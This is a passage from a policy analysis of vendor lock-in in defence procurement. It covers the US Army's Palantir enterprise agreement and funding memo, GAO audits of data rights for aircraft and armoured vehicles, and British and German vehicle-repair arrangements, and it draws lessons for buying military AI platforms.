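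The practical cost of leaving grows as the Army places orders. HigherGov's August 2025 record lists the first order, for Army Forces Command, at about $10.0 million, and Federal Compass later put it at $52 million. Another order, also listed on HigherGov, pays Palantir to work the Army's intelligence data platform into 13 courses at the military intelligence school at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. If the Army changed platforms, someone would have to rewrite those courses and retrain the people who had taken them, an expense that no termination clause covers.

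### The argument over consolidation

The Army explained why it wanted one set of terms for buying Palantir products in a May 2025 public notice, *Enterprise Agreement (EA) for IT Commercial Solutions* (U.S. Army, 2025). It was managing more than 75 separate purchases, each with its own solicitations, negotiations, modifications and renewals, often in offices that worked independently. One set of terms would reduce that work and remove the fees that other contractors added when they resold Palantir's software to the Army.

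Moyer argued that the Army should use its full buying power to get the largest discount. She told Defense One (2025) that the Army needed to ask whether it had bought the same thing from one vendor more than once, at different prices. Itemised prices should help, because offices had previously bought whole packages, including tools they did not expect to use. The U.S. Army has since said that the agreed terms and prices in another enterprise contract save both sides weeks of negotiation.

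These are sensible aims, and some strengthen the Army as a buyer. A single team that sees every order can judge prices better than dozens of offices that each see one. The Army also already relied on Palantir before the agreement, through 75 contracts.

The case against the agreement is mainly about competition. HigherGov lists it as a sole-source award with one bid, on the ground that only one company could supply the product. In its notice, the Army argued that only Palantir could directly provide the full range of Palantir's products with current security approvals at every level required. That is almost true by definition, and it leaves open whether another firm's software could do the same work. The Army posted the notice on a Friday and wanted responses by the following Wednesday, with a public holiday in between, so few rivals could have prepared a serious alternative.

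The Army also counted Palantir's existing connections to hundreds of military systems as an advantage and noted that the company had won earlier contracts through rigorous competition. This is the fundamental transformation Williamson described, and it can happen even when the competitions are fair.

The Army promised that the agreement would not replace competition on any future programme. In another version of the notice, it added that the agreement would give Palantir no competitive advantage. Moyer told DefenseScoop that if Palantir won a later programme, the Army would use the agreement to get its discounts. The first promise has some support. *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Palantir won a $48.1 million contract for ammunition software in September 2026 after a six-week, three-phase selection. The software will replace nine older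 systems, and Palantir will support it for five years after a year of development.

The second promise is harder to keep. An office with an urgent need can order from Palantir under terms already agreed, while a competition takes at least several weeks of its staff's time, so Palantir has an advantage even if nobody favours it. The Army could offset some of that advantage by signing similar agreements with competing firms, and Moyer said it had 10 to 15 under negotiation. These agreements would help only if the firms' products could replace one another.

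### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On 4 August 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a one-page memo, "Funding Palantir". He directed the Pentagon's acquisition chief and comptroller to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services through 31 March 2027, and to work with the armed services on finding money for April 2027 to the end of 2028, "as needed". Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the department and its main contractors understand delays in producing and maintaining munitions and the vehicles that deliver them, and that this had already improved some processes. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, found nothing in the memo to show which products the money would buy or which budget it would come from.

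Two sources told Vincent that the memo grew out of Business Operators for National Defense (BOND), a programme the Pentagon launched in February 2026. BOND brings selected executives from private companies into military procurement to find ways around bureaucratic delays. An unnamed official described the memo as a standard "planning directive" and said the department routinely issued similar ones for other firms, but declined to give an example.

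US law normally requires open competition, with limited exceptions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*, lists several, including urgency, a single responsible source, critical follow-on work and national security. Feinberg cited none of these and did not say which contract would be used to spend the money. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, also notes the missing justification.

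The U.S. Army's notice *Army Vantage, Sole Source, Follow-on, PEO EIS ARDAP* announced an earlier contract to continue a data platform that Palantir had developed. In it, the Army cited the regulation on single sources and confirmed that it had an approved justification.

The omission from the memo does not show that the purchase was unlawful, because contracting officers normally write a justification when they prepare an award, which happens after a budget instruction. They may not need a new justification. If the services fall within the scope of the 2025 enterprise agreement, any Pentagon office can order them under it and rely on the Army's original sole-source finding. A finding that the Army made to merge its existing contracts would then also cover orders from across the Pentagon.

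The order of decisions is more troubling because it departs from the usual procurement cycle. The department's second most senior official named the supplier and the amount, and subordinates had to find the funds. A contracting officer who then had to certify that no other firm could do the work would be in an awkward position. The memo still could not commit money for the later years, because Congress had not yet appropriated funds for much of the period up to the end of 2028.

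### What the secret terms prevent anyone from concluding

There are ordinary reasons for secrecy. Some of Palantir's military work is reportedly classified, and a firm that gives one customer a large discount would not want other customers to ask for the same. The Army also withholds details of smaller purchases. Army Contracting Command's *Limited Sources Justification* (2024) supports an order for Palantir software without full competition, and the name of the office that wanted the software is blacked out in the public copy.

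Without the old and new prices, outsiders cannot check whether consolidation saved money. The Army's announcement of the Palantir agreement promised "significant cost efficiencies" but gave no figure. The Pentagon did give a figure for its ten-year, $7 billion agreement with Oracle, on which it expects to save $441 million, according to *Oracle awarded 10-year $7 billion Pentagon deal to supply Department of War* (Collins, 2026). That is about 6 per cent if the department spends the full amount. Outsiders can at least ask how the Pentagon arrived at the Oracle figure.

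The undisclosed minimum probably matters less now, because the Army had met it by the end of 2025 unless it was above $414.1 million. The licence is a more serious gap in the public terms. Replacing Palantir would be much cheaper if the Army had a right to export the ontology in a usable format and Palantir had a duty to help a successor for six months. If the Army has neither protection, its freedom to stop ordering may be of little use. The public terms don't settle this, so they can't show whether the Army merely relies on Palantir or depends on it.

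## What audits of aircraft maintenance found

Much more information is public about older equipment than about the Palantir agreement, because American auditors have been examining for more than twenty years why military mechanics cannot repair some of their own aircraft.

GAO's September 2025 study of data rights is the fullest recent account. It covered five programmes: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Virginia-class submarine and the Stryker armoured vehicle. The auditors read plans and contracts, and interviewed programme offices, maintenance staff and the Pentagon's intellectual property specialists.

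All five programmes had experienced vendor lock, but GAO had picked systems whose trouble with data rights it or others had already reported. The cases can therefore show how missing data delays a repair, but not how common such delays are across the American forces. GAO also interviewed people on the government's side, so the study rarely explains why a manufacturer refused to sell its data or what price it wanted.

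The Pentagon also surveyed more than 200 programmes. Half of the respondents had gaps in data or rights that hindered competition or in-house maintenance. Most had been unable to overcome these obstacles, and nearly half said that the price proposed for the missing material was not fair and reasonable. Those views on price come only from the buyers, but the results suggest that the problems are not limited to the five programmes.

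### The F/A-18

Maintainers of the F/A-18 have tried for more than a decade to buy the data rights for certain radio-frequency cables. Only the original manufacturer can make the cables, and it generally repairs them on its own schedule. The maintainers considered reverse engineering the cables or buying spares to stock, but decided both would cost too much. Instead, they take cables from grounded aircraft, a practice known as cannibalisation. This adds to their workload and, if they do it too often, reduces the number of aircraft that can fly.

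A fighter is worth far more than the cable it needs to fly. This puts the Navy in much the same position as a publisher whose newspaper must come out tomorrow, and the manufacturer can benefit without making any threats.

The ships in the study had similar problems. When a crane's hydraulic motor broke on a Littoral Combat Ship, a qualified ship repair firm would not replace the motor unless the original manufacturer was present. The ship waited two and a half weeks, which shipyard officials considered quick.

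The Navy did better when it ordered its last F/A-18s. It bought a full technical data package under the negotiated licence with three groups of data. Such a package is detailed enough for a competent manufacturer to reproduce the product without the original designer's help. It may have helped that the manufacturer could still lose the sale. GAO gives no price for the package, so its account doesn't establish whether the Navy got good value.

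The Navy must also check what the contractor delivers. Two people examine 5 per cent of the documents in each delivery and return the whole delivery if they find an error. They have rejected about 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor had marked the data improperly. Depots use these markings to determine who may see a drawing, so if nobody corrects the errors, the Navy could lose the practical use of rights it has already paid for.

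Other programmes have lost track of which rights they own. An Air Force team built a tool that searches old contracts, and the F-15 programme used it to find that the government already had full rights to a troublesome part. The Global Hawk drone programme estimated that it had saved $1.75 million in staff time by using the tool. But no single programme wanted to pay for a tool that benefited all of them, and by February 2025 only the team that built it could use it.

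### The F-35

Military maintainers lack the technical data to repair the F-35's serious corrosion without contractors. The contractors have too few staff to keep up, so repairs take longer. The programme is buying the data piece by piece so that maintainers can do more of the work themselves.

Even the data the programme receives may be of limited use. Lockheed Martin, the prime contractor, delivers static copies from its own computer systems, and one official told GAO that these are often out of date. To see the current version, the programme pays for access to the contractor's systems. Such access lets the government oversee a contractor and saves it the cost of managing the data. But Army officials quoted in GAO's *Weapons Acquisition* (2006) warned that it may not include the right to use the data if the government later wants someone else to do the work.

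In 2014 GAO recommended that the Pentagon write an intellectual property strategy for the F-35, setting out the data rights it had, the critical data it needed and what they would cost. The programme released a strategy in July 2025. By then it had delivered hundreds of aircraft and lost most of the bargaining power a buyer has before a purchase. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) still listed the recommendation as not fully implemented. Officials told GAO in 2023 that many projects to help maintainers do more had never started because the data cost too much or negotiations with suppliers took too long.

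American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 67 per cent of the time in fiscal 2021 and 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. The programme office found many causes, so missing data alone does not explain the fleet's poor condition. The causes included too few spare parts, slow depots, limited factory capacity and several versions of the aircraft that each need different maintenance. The office also blamed the programme and the armed services for buying aircraft before they had paid for enough repair capacity. Air Force officials attributed part of the fall in 2025 to new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late.

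GAO's evidence supports the claim that data gaps delay particular repairs, but GAO does not separate the effect of missing data from these other causes or estimate how many more aircraft would fly if the government had the data. The programme's recovery plan would add about $13.7 billion to planned spending through fiscal 2031, mostly for parts and repairs. The plan includes some data costs for maintenance projects but does not resolve the wider problem of access to data.

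### The same problem in 2006

Two decades ago, GAO found that seven Army and Air Force programmes had changed their support plans because they lacked data rights. Three of the programmes were for aircraft, and the Air Force had made a different, fairly understandable decision when it bought them.

The Air Force did not buy maintenance data for the C-17 transport because it did not expect its own depots to maintain the aircraft. In 2001 it concluded that some of the work was part of the core capability that the law requires government depots to keep for emergencies. The prime contractor could not supply the data for many components because it had never acquired the rights from its own suppliers. The supplier of the inertial navigation unit refused to provide repair data, saying the unit derived from a commercial product.

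The Air Force left some suppliers' data out of its purchase of the F-22 fighter to reduce the price. It later had to negotiate for the data one component at a time, and when GAO reported, it had contracts covering data for four components.

The purchase of the C-130J transport is the closest of the three to a purchase of commercial AI. The Air Force bought the aircraft as a commercial item, so it did not get the data for parts that older C-130s lacked. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2004 that the Air Force had not justified treating the aircraft as commercial. A year later the Air Force tried to buy the rights to the missing data, but the manufacturer declined to sell them. The Air Force then planned about 90 partnerships, covering some 300 components, in which its depots would provide the buildings and workers and suppliers would provide the data. Officials had not worked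 out the cost of managing so many partnerships.

Pentagon policy at the time encouraged such decisions. In a 2001 memorandum, its senior acquisition official suggested that buying performance might remove the need for data or rights. In 2002 the department agreed with GAO that it should stress the importance of technical data, but in 2003 it dropped the rule that programme managers must provide for long-term access to the data.

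The department also accepted all three recommendations in the 2025 study, which were to improve guidance, assess tools for checking data, and create a way to share lessons between programmes. In September 2026 GAO listed all three as open. The Pentagon expects to publish the guidance in July 2027, and its intellectual property specialists said they lacked the resources for a technical assessment of the tools.

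### The F-35's logistics software

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) is the closest precedent in these audits for a military AI platform. Lockheed Martin developed it, with more than 65 applications, to plan missions, order parts and track maintenance for every F-35. Squadrons put data into local servers, which pass it through a national server to a single central computer. GAO reported in March 2020 that Lockheed Martin owned that computer.

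The auditors visited five American bases and heard from more than 160 users. People at all five said that ALIS was working better than it had five years before, but they also described problems much more serious than slow screens.

Many F-35 parts have an electronic record that includes how much longer the part can stay in service. If the record is missing or wrong, ALIS marks the aircraft as unfit to fly, even when mechanics know they have fitted a sound part correctly. The Pentagon's inspector general found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one location in June 2018 had no such record. Some commanders flew the aircraft anyway, and users worried that squadrons which kept ignoring false alarms would eventually ignore a real one. People at one base estimated they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year manually tracking information that ALIS should have held.

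Squadrons sent requests to the contractor to get faults fixed. They could not search other squadrons' requests for existing solutions, and an answer could take months. The Marine Corps had planned to run ALIS with its own personnel but found it too hard to train and keep specialists, so it used more contractors.

The government was partly responsible for these problems. Diana Maurer, the GAO director in charge of the audit, told Federal News Network that the original documents required little more than a logistics information system. They did not specify how easily squadrons should be able to deploy it or how accurate its data should be. Without a standard for the whole system, testers could establish only whether a new version worked better than the last one. GAO recommended proper performance measures in 2014, and the Pentagon showed in April 2026 that it had them, according to GAO's record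 of the case. The Pentagon was therefore weak at specifying and judging the software long before trying to replace it.

By September 2019 ALIS had about 4,700 open faults, a third of which dated from 2017 or earlier. Major updates could take up to 18 months. An Air Force team called Mad Hatter tried having programmers work directly with users from one squadron. It soon had a simple tool for searching maintenance instructions, but did not connect it to the working system. The F-35 programme office and Lockheed Martin each had its own redesign project.

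To lead the work itself, the Pentagon needed material such as the 8 million lines of source code for ALIS. Officials told GAO that they had struggled to get such material from the contractor and did not know how much they would obtain. Some wanted to reuse parts of the old code because starting again would take too long, while others wanted to replace it completely because they considered it too old and insecure.

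The Pentagon planned to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). In March 2020 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that ODIN, with new hardware and software, would start to replace ALIS by the end of that year. Defense Daily later reported that the government would have the data rights to ODIN, whereas Lockheed Martin had owned the rights to ALIS data.

ALIS was still in use in fiscal 2025, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. The report refers to plans to move ALIS software onto ODIN, and recommends that the programme first confirm it has fixed known security weaknesses. GAO's record describes ODIN both as the new name for ALIS and as its name once the upgrade is finished. ODIN began as a replacement but now looks more like a gradual upgrade, which is not surprising, since more than 400 aircraft already relied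 on ALIS when the redesign began and had to keep flying throughout.

The damage ALIS did is harder to measure. Estimates from individual bases put the flying time lost to its problems at between 0.5 and 9 per cent. Some of these estimates left out both the aircraft that commanders flew despite a warning and the hours mechanics spent on workarounds. Spare parts shortages probably grounded more aircraft than ALIS did.

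### Paying for working aircraft

The manufacturer knows the aircraft better than anyone, which is a good reason to leave maintenance to it. But a firm paid for each repair and spare part earns more when the aircraft breaks down. Under performance-based logistics, the government instead pays a fixed price for a set level of performance over several years, so a contractor that makes a part more reliable can keep what it saves on repairs. The contractor needs time to recover the cost of such improvements, which is a sensible reason for a long contract.

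Britain used availability contracts for its Tornado and Typhoon fighters, paying industry to keep aircraft ready to fly instead of buying each repair separately. An air force with such a contract has less immediate need for technical drawings, and it would benefit from lower costs or more flying hours. But those benefits would not show whether it could still do the work itself or give it to another firm, which depends on the data and skills it keeps during the contract.

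The American F-35 programme has used a milder form of the idea, adding incentive fees to its main contract with Lockheed Martin. Between 2020 and 2023 it paid the company more than $114 million of the about $269 million available for improving readiness and parts supply. GAO found that both generally stagnated or got worse in that time.

One reason was that the company could earn fees for results well below what the armed services required. Officials said the contractor had a lot of leverage in the negotiations and that the services required more than contractors would consider possible. The contract also allowed both sides to adjust the results for delays that were not the contractor's fault, such as maintenance that a service had postponed. GAO found that these adjustments appeared to follow the contract, but they raised the fee for full readiness in 19 of 39 periods. The company received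 more than $55 million for that measure, compared with an estimated $30 million without the adjustments.

The adjustments meant that the government paid extra for a level of readiness its squadrons did not have, although it is reasonable not to penalise a firm for someone else's delay. The programme office has since moved its incentives towards the supply of parts, over which the contractor has more control. In 2024 it set a target of 77 per cent for one measure of supply that already stood at 76 per cent.

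The programme office also struggled to keep track of what it owed. It used a different formula from the one in the contract without recording the change, and it gave the auditors three versions of the payment spreadsheet. The unrecorded formula happened to save the government an estimated $3.7 million. But a ministry that pays for results needs skilled staff to measure them, even if it does no repairs itself.

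The engine contractor, Pratt & Whitney, works for the same programme office on the same aircraft. It had earlier problems but has met its sustainment targets since 2022. Contractor support can therefore meet agreed targets, although the comparison does not explain why one firm met them and the other did not.

The government can sign a performance contract and still secure data rights. In 2004 GAO warned that managers with such contracts might obtain only the data they needed to supervise the contractor, which would leave them without an alternative if the arrangement failed. By 2006 the Air Force was trying one remedy, the priced option, which lets the government buy the data later at a price agreed in the original contract. The government then doesn't have to negotiate for the data after it has come to depend on the manufacturer for maintenance.

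### What carries over to AI

The problem with the C-17's suppliers could easily recur with AI. If a platform company builds its product around a model licensed from another developer, it cannot give the ministry rights to the model that it doesn't have. The ministry would need to ask about each important component before signing, as the Air Force might have done with the navigation unit. The F-35's out-of-date files are also a warning, because a right to read documentation on a vendor's system is of little use if the ministry loses access when the contract ends.

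Physical shortages mostly do not carry over to software, which does not corrode and costs almost nothing to copy, so a squadron will never have to take a program from one computer to get another working. It may still have to wait for the supplier's engineers, as the users of ALIS did.

A technical data package also stays useful much longer for hardware than for an AI model. A drawing of an F/A-18 cable remains useful for as long as the Navy flies that version of the aircraft. If the Navy bought a targeting model the same way, with one large payment at the end of production, drift would soon reduce the value of its copy. The Navy would need a new delivery with each release, or its own staff to retrain the model.

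The F-35's onboard software shows how much work a new release can take. The programme planned three iterations of one version and needed at least thirteen. It intended to release that version in March 2023 but had not done so by the end of fiscal 2025. In that year alone, testers wrote 17 fault reports, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions, according to DOT&E. AI models may be easier to update than a fighter's combat software, but they carry the same risk.

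A ministry also faces less pressure to discover gaps in its rights to an AI product. The Air Force found out what it lacked for the C-17 and F-22 when it had to give work to its own depots. American law also generally bars a service from spending more than half of its depot maintenance money on contractors. A commercial AI subscription seems unlikely to force a similar check of the ministry's rights.

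## What audits of tank and armoured-vehicle maintenance found

The US Army's armoured vehicles have many of the same gaps in technical data as its aircraft. The Army's depots have also lost practice because the Army stopped paying for much of their work, a decision that had little to do with contractors. Britain and Germany have gone further by changing who owns the workshops.

### Eighteen vehicles

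In September 2025, the same month as its study of data rights, GAO published an audit of 18 types of ground vehicle, 11 from the Army and seven from the Marine Corps. All are large programmes, from the Abrams tank to the Humvee. The auditors collected ten years of figures on availability and overhauls, and nine years of Army maintenance costs. They also listed nine common problems from earlier reviews and asked the officials responsible for each vehicle which ones applied.

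The Army wants 90 per cent of each type of vehicle to be "fully mission capable", or ready for every mission it might be given. None of the 11 types reached that goal in fiscal 2024, and all were less available than when the figures began. Officials reported parts shortages and problems with technical data for all 18 vehicles.

The officials did not estimate how much each problem mattered, and GAO lists no manufacturers among those it interviewed. The public version also leaves out the availability rates, which the Pentagon considers sensitive.

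Wider rights would not have helped with some of the Army's technical data problems. The Army still uses handmade drawings from the 1960s for its M113 personnel carrier, and a former supplier of its armoured recovery vehicle lost the vehicle's technical data when it went out of business. A full copy in the Army's own files would have helped in the second case. In other cases, missing data caused the shortage of parts. The Army had no data on the doors of its medium trucks to give to a new manufacturer, and reverse-engineering them took several years.

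### The Abrams tank

Separate manufacturers own the technical data for the Abrams, its engine and its transmission, so an agreement with one would not end the Army's dependence on the other two. Officials told GAO that the Army sends these firms repairs that its own depots could do if they had the data. Even after buying the data, the Army can wait a long time for the manufacturer to update it when a new version of the engine or transmission comes out.

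Maintaining the Abrams fleet cost $384.0 million in fiscal 2023, $181.3 million more than in 2015, although the Army had 51 fewer tanks. The cost per tank nearly doubled, to about $99,000. GAO gives these figures in constant 2023 dollars, so general inflation does not explain the increase. Parts account for $180.4 million of the increase.

The audit does not show that the manufacturers' control of the data caused the whole increase. Spending on parts includes items that the Army's own depots supply, so it does not measure what the Army pays the owners of the data. Officials also said they could not find a manufacturer for some critical engine and transmission components. Units often strip useful parts from a tank before sending it to the depot, which then has to order replacements. To isolate the cost of the missing data, an auditor would need to compare the manufacturer's price for a repair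 with the depot's cost for the same job, but GAO publishes neither figure.

### Why the depots lost work and skills

An overhaul restores a worn vehicle to nearly new condition. Army depots overhauled 1,285 of the Army's own vehicles in fiscal 2015 and only 12 in fiscal 2024. (The audit's summary puts the first figure at 1,278, but the numbers for individual vehicles add up to 1,285.)

| Vehicles overhauled at Army depots | For the US Army, 2015 | For the US Army, 2024 | For foreign forces, 2015 | For foreign forces, 2024 |
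|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks and Humvees | 1,242 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Mine-resistant vehicles | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bradley infantry fighting vehicles | 14 | 11 | 0 | 65 |
| Abrams tanks | 0 | 1 | 22 | 0 |
| M113 carriers and recovery vehicles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 1,285 | 12 | 22 | 117 |

*Fiscal years, added up from GAO's figures for each vehicle. The depots overhauled no Strykers, Paladin howitzers or Joint Light Tactical Vehicles in either year.*

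Almost all of the fall from 1,285 to 12 was in trucks, Humvees and mine-resistant vehicles. The Army had only 14 of its own combat vehicles overhauled in 2015, so the fall is not evidence that tank repair collapsed. The number of combat vehicles overhauled rose to 111 in 2016, nearly all of them Strykers, before it fell back.

The Army chose not to pay for more overhauls, and a senior official told GAO that the Army had accepted the operational risk to its vehicles. Even if the depots had owned every drawing they wanted, they would have had only those 12 Army vehicles to overhaul. The Army made up for part of the lost work by upgrading older Abrams tanks and Strykers and taking parts from vehicles it was retiring. Even so, officials said the decline in overhauls had reduced the availability of eight of the 11 types. It also raised the cost of some repairs, because vehicles were in worse condition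 when repairs began.

Officials linked the shortage of work to higher turnover among experienced staff and to gaps in skills. The remaining depot work on the Abrams does not require taking the tank fully apart, so mechanics get less practice at the hardest jobs. The Bradley programme had to reassign or release experienced staff. The shortage of skills on the Stryker became obvious when the Army had to repair vehicles for Ukraine. Mechanics need practice to keep these skills, as software engineers probably do, so a depot can lose the skills while the government still owns the building and employs the staff.

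In fiscal 2023 the depots overhauled 116 Abrams tanks for foreign forces and four for the US Army. Officials said that such work let the depots keep more staff and gave mechanics practice. Foreign orders are not a dependable substitute for US Army work, because the next year the depots overhauled no foreign Abrams.

The evidence on skills is weaker than the evidence on overhauls. GAO reports what officials said, but did not count how many people left or test what the remaining staff could do. In 2018 it recommended that the Army and Marine Corps assess whether their depots' hiring, training and retention programmes worked, and neither had done so by May 2025. The officials' account of the Abrams is also hard to reconcile with the figures. The depots overhauled none of the Army's own Abrams tanks from 2015 to 2018 and 26 in 2021, so the decline officials described must have started from the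 2021 peak or from before 2015.

Lost skills could still make the Army more dependent on contractors later, because even if it bought the data for the Abrams transmission, it would need mechanics who knew how to use that data.

The Marine Corps also cut its overhauls, from 725 to 163, but its officials did not think that lower funding had reduced availability. They were retiring two of the vehicles, and two others were too new to need an overhaul. The Marines continued to overhaul three established types regularly, and about 80 per cent or more of each could perform at least one mission in 2024, a looser standard than the Army's. One of the three, the Light Armored Vehicle, still cost $70.9 million more to maintain than in 2015. Most of the increase was depot labour, but the Marines also had to buy components such as the electronic drive from the manufacturer because the depot could not repair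 them. Regular work had kept the depot in practice without giving it the means to repair everything. (The Marine Corps warned GAO that its depot figures might be incomplete.)

### The Stryker

The Stryker is an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle made by General Dynamics Land Systems, which also makes the Abrams. The Army has repeatedly failed to buy unlimited data rights for the base vehicle, according to GAO's study of data rights. In 2024 the Army gave the prime contractor a sole-source contract for technical support, worth about $534 million over five years.

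That is about $107 million a year, but not all of it is the cost of vendor lock, because the Army would have had to pay someone for engineering support anyway. The cost of the lock is the difference between this price and what a competitor would have charged, which is unknown because there was no competition. For components where the Army does have the data, it has held competitions for some services, such as training soldiers on new equipment.

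The Army did better when it bought a new gun system for the Stryker, the Medium Caliber Weapon System. It gave bidders a better rating if they offered broader data rights, and it obtained a complete technical data package for the weapon and its integration with the vehicle. Bidders that withheld data risked losing the contract, a risk the maker of the base vehicle no longer faced because it had already won its own.

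GAO does not report what the Army paid for these rights, and bidders may have added the cost to their prices. The programme office also had to review the package, which came in at least 1,274 separate deliveries. It assigned them to one reviewer, and officials were not sure that the office had reviewed everything it received for the Stryker as a whole. The Army still depends on the sole-source contract for the base vehicle.

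A ministry tied to an AI platform could use the same method whenever it bought an addition that several firms could supply, such as a new vehicle-recognition model. It could then obtain rights to the model and to the software connecting it to the platform, but not to the platform itself.

The Stryker fleet's maintenance costs fell by $71.7 million between fiscal 2015 and 2023, to about $184 million, while those of the Abrams rose. Missing data therefore does not always coincide with rising costs. Officials told GAO that the Army had upgraded or retired older Strykers and overhauled vehicles returning from Afghanistan.

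These savings may be smaller than they look. The figures end before the Army signed the 2024 support contract, and they cover parts and depot work, so they may omit engineering support. At $107 million a year, the new contract costs more than half as much as all the maintenance that GAO counted in 2023. Although spending fell, the Stryker missed the Army's readiness goal in every year of the audit, partly because the Army's distribution system struggled to get parts that were in stock to the mechanics in the units.

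### Britain's sale of the Defence Support Group

The British government announced in 2010 that it would sell the Defence Support Group (DSG), the state-owned organisation that repaired and overhauled most of the army's vehicles. The government wanted to lower its running costs, concentrate its resources on the front line and give DSG access to investment, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Preferred bidder to run Defence Support Group announced*. The Independent reported that unions and senior military personnel feared for national security. In its last annual report, DSG (2015) described a "protracted" sale and growing anxiety among its staff.

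The engineering company Babcock beat DynCorp International and a joint team from KBR and Rheinmetall to buy the land business (Defense News, 2014). It paid £140 million and took over on 1 April 2015. The ministry kept the electronics and components business. Dunne (2015), a defence minister, told Parliament that Babcock would also receive a ten-year contract worth about £900 million, which would save the army about £500 million, or more than a third.

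The Ministry of Defence's *Land Equipment Service Provision and Transformation Contract* contains some useful protections. The ministry would begin by paying for capacity, such as workshop hours, and then move in stages towards paying for available vehicles. It had the final say on whether Babcock was ready for each stage. It could also extend the contract by up to five years, one year at a time, on the same terms, which protected it against a price increase at renewal. But it had to decide early. To get all five extra years, it had to give the first notice by the end of the fifth year, and its last chance to add even one year came at the end of the ninth.

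In March 2025 the Ministry of Defence announced a five-year extension worth £1.6 billion. In the ministry's *Major £1.6 billion equipment contract to support British Defence jobs*, the general responsible called it a contract amendment, so the terms had evidently changed. Shephard Media's *Babcock secures £1.6 billion MoD contract extension to support British Army readiness* reports that about £1 billion was for Babcock and £600 million for subcontractors. Babcock's share alone is about £200 million a year, more than twice the yearly value of the original contract.

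The increase resembles what economic theory predicts when a long contract ends, but it does not prove that Babcock exploited its position. Prices rose over the decade, and the two contracts may not cover the same work. Vigilance Security Magazine reported at the start that the contract could grow to around £2 billion if the ministry found added services good value. A fair test would compare the price of the same repair under both contracts. The 2025 announcement includes neither that comparison nor a figure for savings since 2015, so it doesn't show whether the army got its £500 million in savings.

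Babcock also does some of the ministry's buying. Babcock DSG (2019), acting as the ministry's agent, announced plans to negotiate a single-source contract with Caterpillar for transmission repairs worth about £12.5 million. It acted as agent again in Babcock Land Defence's *Remanufacture, Repair and Maintenance of TN54 & TN15 Transmissions* (2024). One firm therefore repairs the vehicles, manages much of the stock and negotiates with other suppliers. It learns what fails and what each repair should cost, which the ministry needs to know to judge Babcock's own bills. Babcock's contract with the ministry includes clauses on open-book accounting and audits, but they help only if the ministry has staff who can interpret the accounts.

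The ministry plans to move this work into a wider programme called Land Integrated Operating Services. *UK02 Preliminary Market Engagement* (2026), a notice from its procurement agency, Defence Equipment and Support, shows that it has worked on the design with the current service providers. The notice gives estimated contract dates of August 2027 to January 2036, with a possible extension to 2040. Consulting the current providers makes sense because they know the fleet, but it also gives them a head start over any rival. The Ministry of Defence's *Preliminary Market Engagement RFI* (2026) shows that it was still asking firms about market conditions in May 2026. If a firm without a current contract can make a credible bid, that will be good evidence that the ministry can still replace its supplier.

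### Germany's army repair company

In 2005 the German government and defence industry set up HIL, a joint company to maintain army vehicles. The government ended the partnership in January 2013 and HIL became fully state-owned, according to *Erfolgreiche Konstruktion wird beibehalten* (2017), a release from the German procurement office, BAAINBw. The main contract was due to expire a month later, and the two sides extended it to the end of 2017. The release gives no reason for the takeover, so the case is not evidence that the partnership had failed.

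The ministry next considered selling HIL's repair plants. The Bundesregierung's *Kosten und Umstände der Beratungsleistungen zur Privatisierung der HIL GmbH* (2020), a government answer to members of parliament, reports that the ministry paid a law firm and a consultancy €31.66 million for help with the project between June 2016 and December 2019. The tank makers Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and Rheinmetall submitted early offers, as did a consortium of two smaller firms. If either tank maker had won, the army could have depended on one company to both design and overhaul some of its vehicles.

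The state already owned the plants where mechanics used repair documents, but it needed outside lawyers to work out its legal position. Among other things, the lawyers examined who held the rights to the documents, whether staff on loan to a new owner could use them, and what rights applied to individual vehicle systems.

The ministry cancelled the sale in October 2019. The government said that it wanted strong maintenance for the army's vehicles and that defending Germany and its allies had become more important again. Members of parliament who asked about the costs also cited reports that comments from the federal audit office had influenced the decision. Hart and colleagues had given the end of the Soviet Union as an example of a change that no contract could have anticipated, and Germany was now responding to a change in the opposite direction. Because it still owned the plants, it could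 change its plans without buying them back or renegotiating with a new owner, although it had spent the €31.66 million.

HIL's 2017 agreement has no end date, even though the company is state-owned. It promises the army a set level of vehicle availability, similar to what Britain hoped to get from Babcock. In December 2023 the procurement office and HIL signed an amended contract worth €13.4 billion, according to the Bundeswehr's *Procurement office and HIL GmbH agree on the future course*. They plan to increase in-house maintenance by almost 15 per cent, to 5.8 million working hours a year, and to have about 3,500 employees by 2031. The Bundeswehr credits HIL with reducing its overall maintenance costs but gives no figure, so the evidence for savings is no better than in Britain.

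HIL also still relies on private firms. In 2026 it contracted out repairs to electronic assemblies for the Leopard 2 tank (HIL, *Werksinstandsetzung von div. elektronische Baugruppen der Systeme Leopard 2 Familie*, 2026) and sought firms to maintain its Eagle vehicles until 2030 (HIL, *Werksinstandhaltung von Systemen EAGLE W82*, 2026). It had earlier asked for industry support inside its own workshops for vehicles of the older Leopard 1 family (HIL, 2024). HIL may lack the data for some of this work, or it may not have enough mechanics yet.

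## What statistical studies of government contracts find

The audits rarely show what a service would have cost under other conditions, such as what the Stryker support contract would have cost with a second bidder. Economists can sometimes estimate this by comparing thousands of contracts, if some had more competition or a better buyer for reasons unrelated to the purchase. Nearly all of this evidence comes from the US government. Much of it concerns defence or information technology (IT), including software, but none concerns military AI.

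### What happened when defence firms merged

In 1993, as defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, William Perry, urged defence executives to merge their companies. By 2000 the five largest contractors received 31.3 per cent of Pentagon contract spending, up from 21.7 per cent in 1990. In *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, Carril and Duggan (2020) used four large mergers to study what happens when the Pentagon has fewer suppliers to choose from. They grouped 4.3 million contract actions (awards and later changes) from fiscal 1985 to 2001 into 97 markets, such as guided missiles or medical services.

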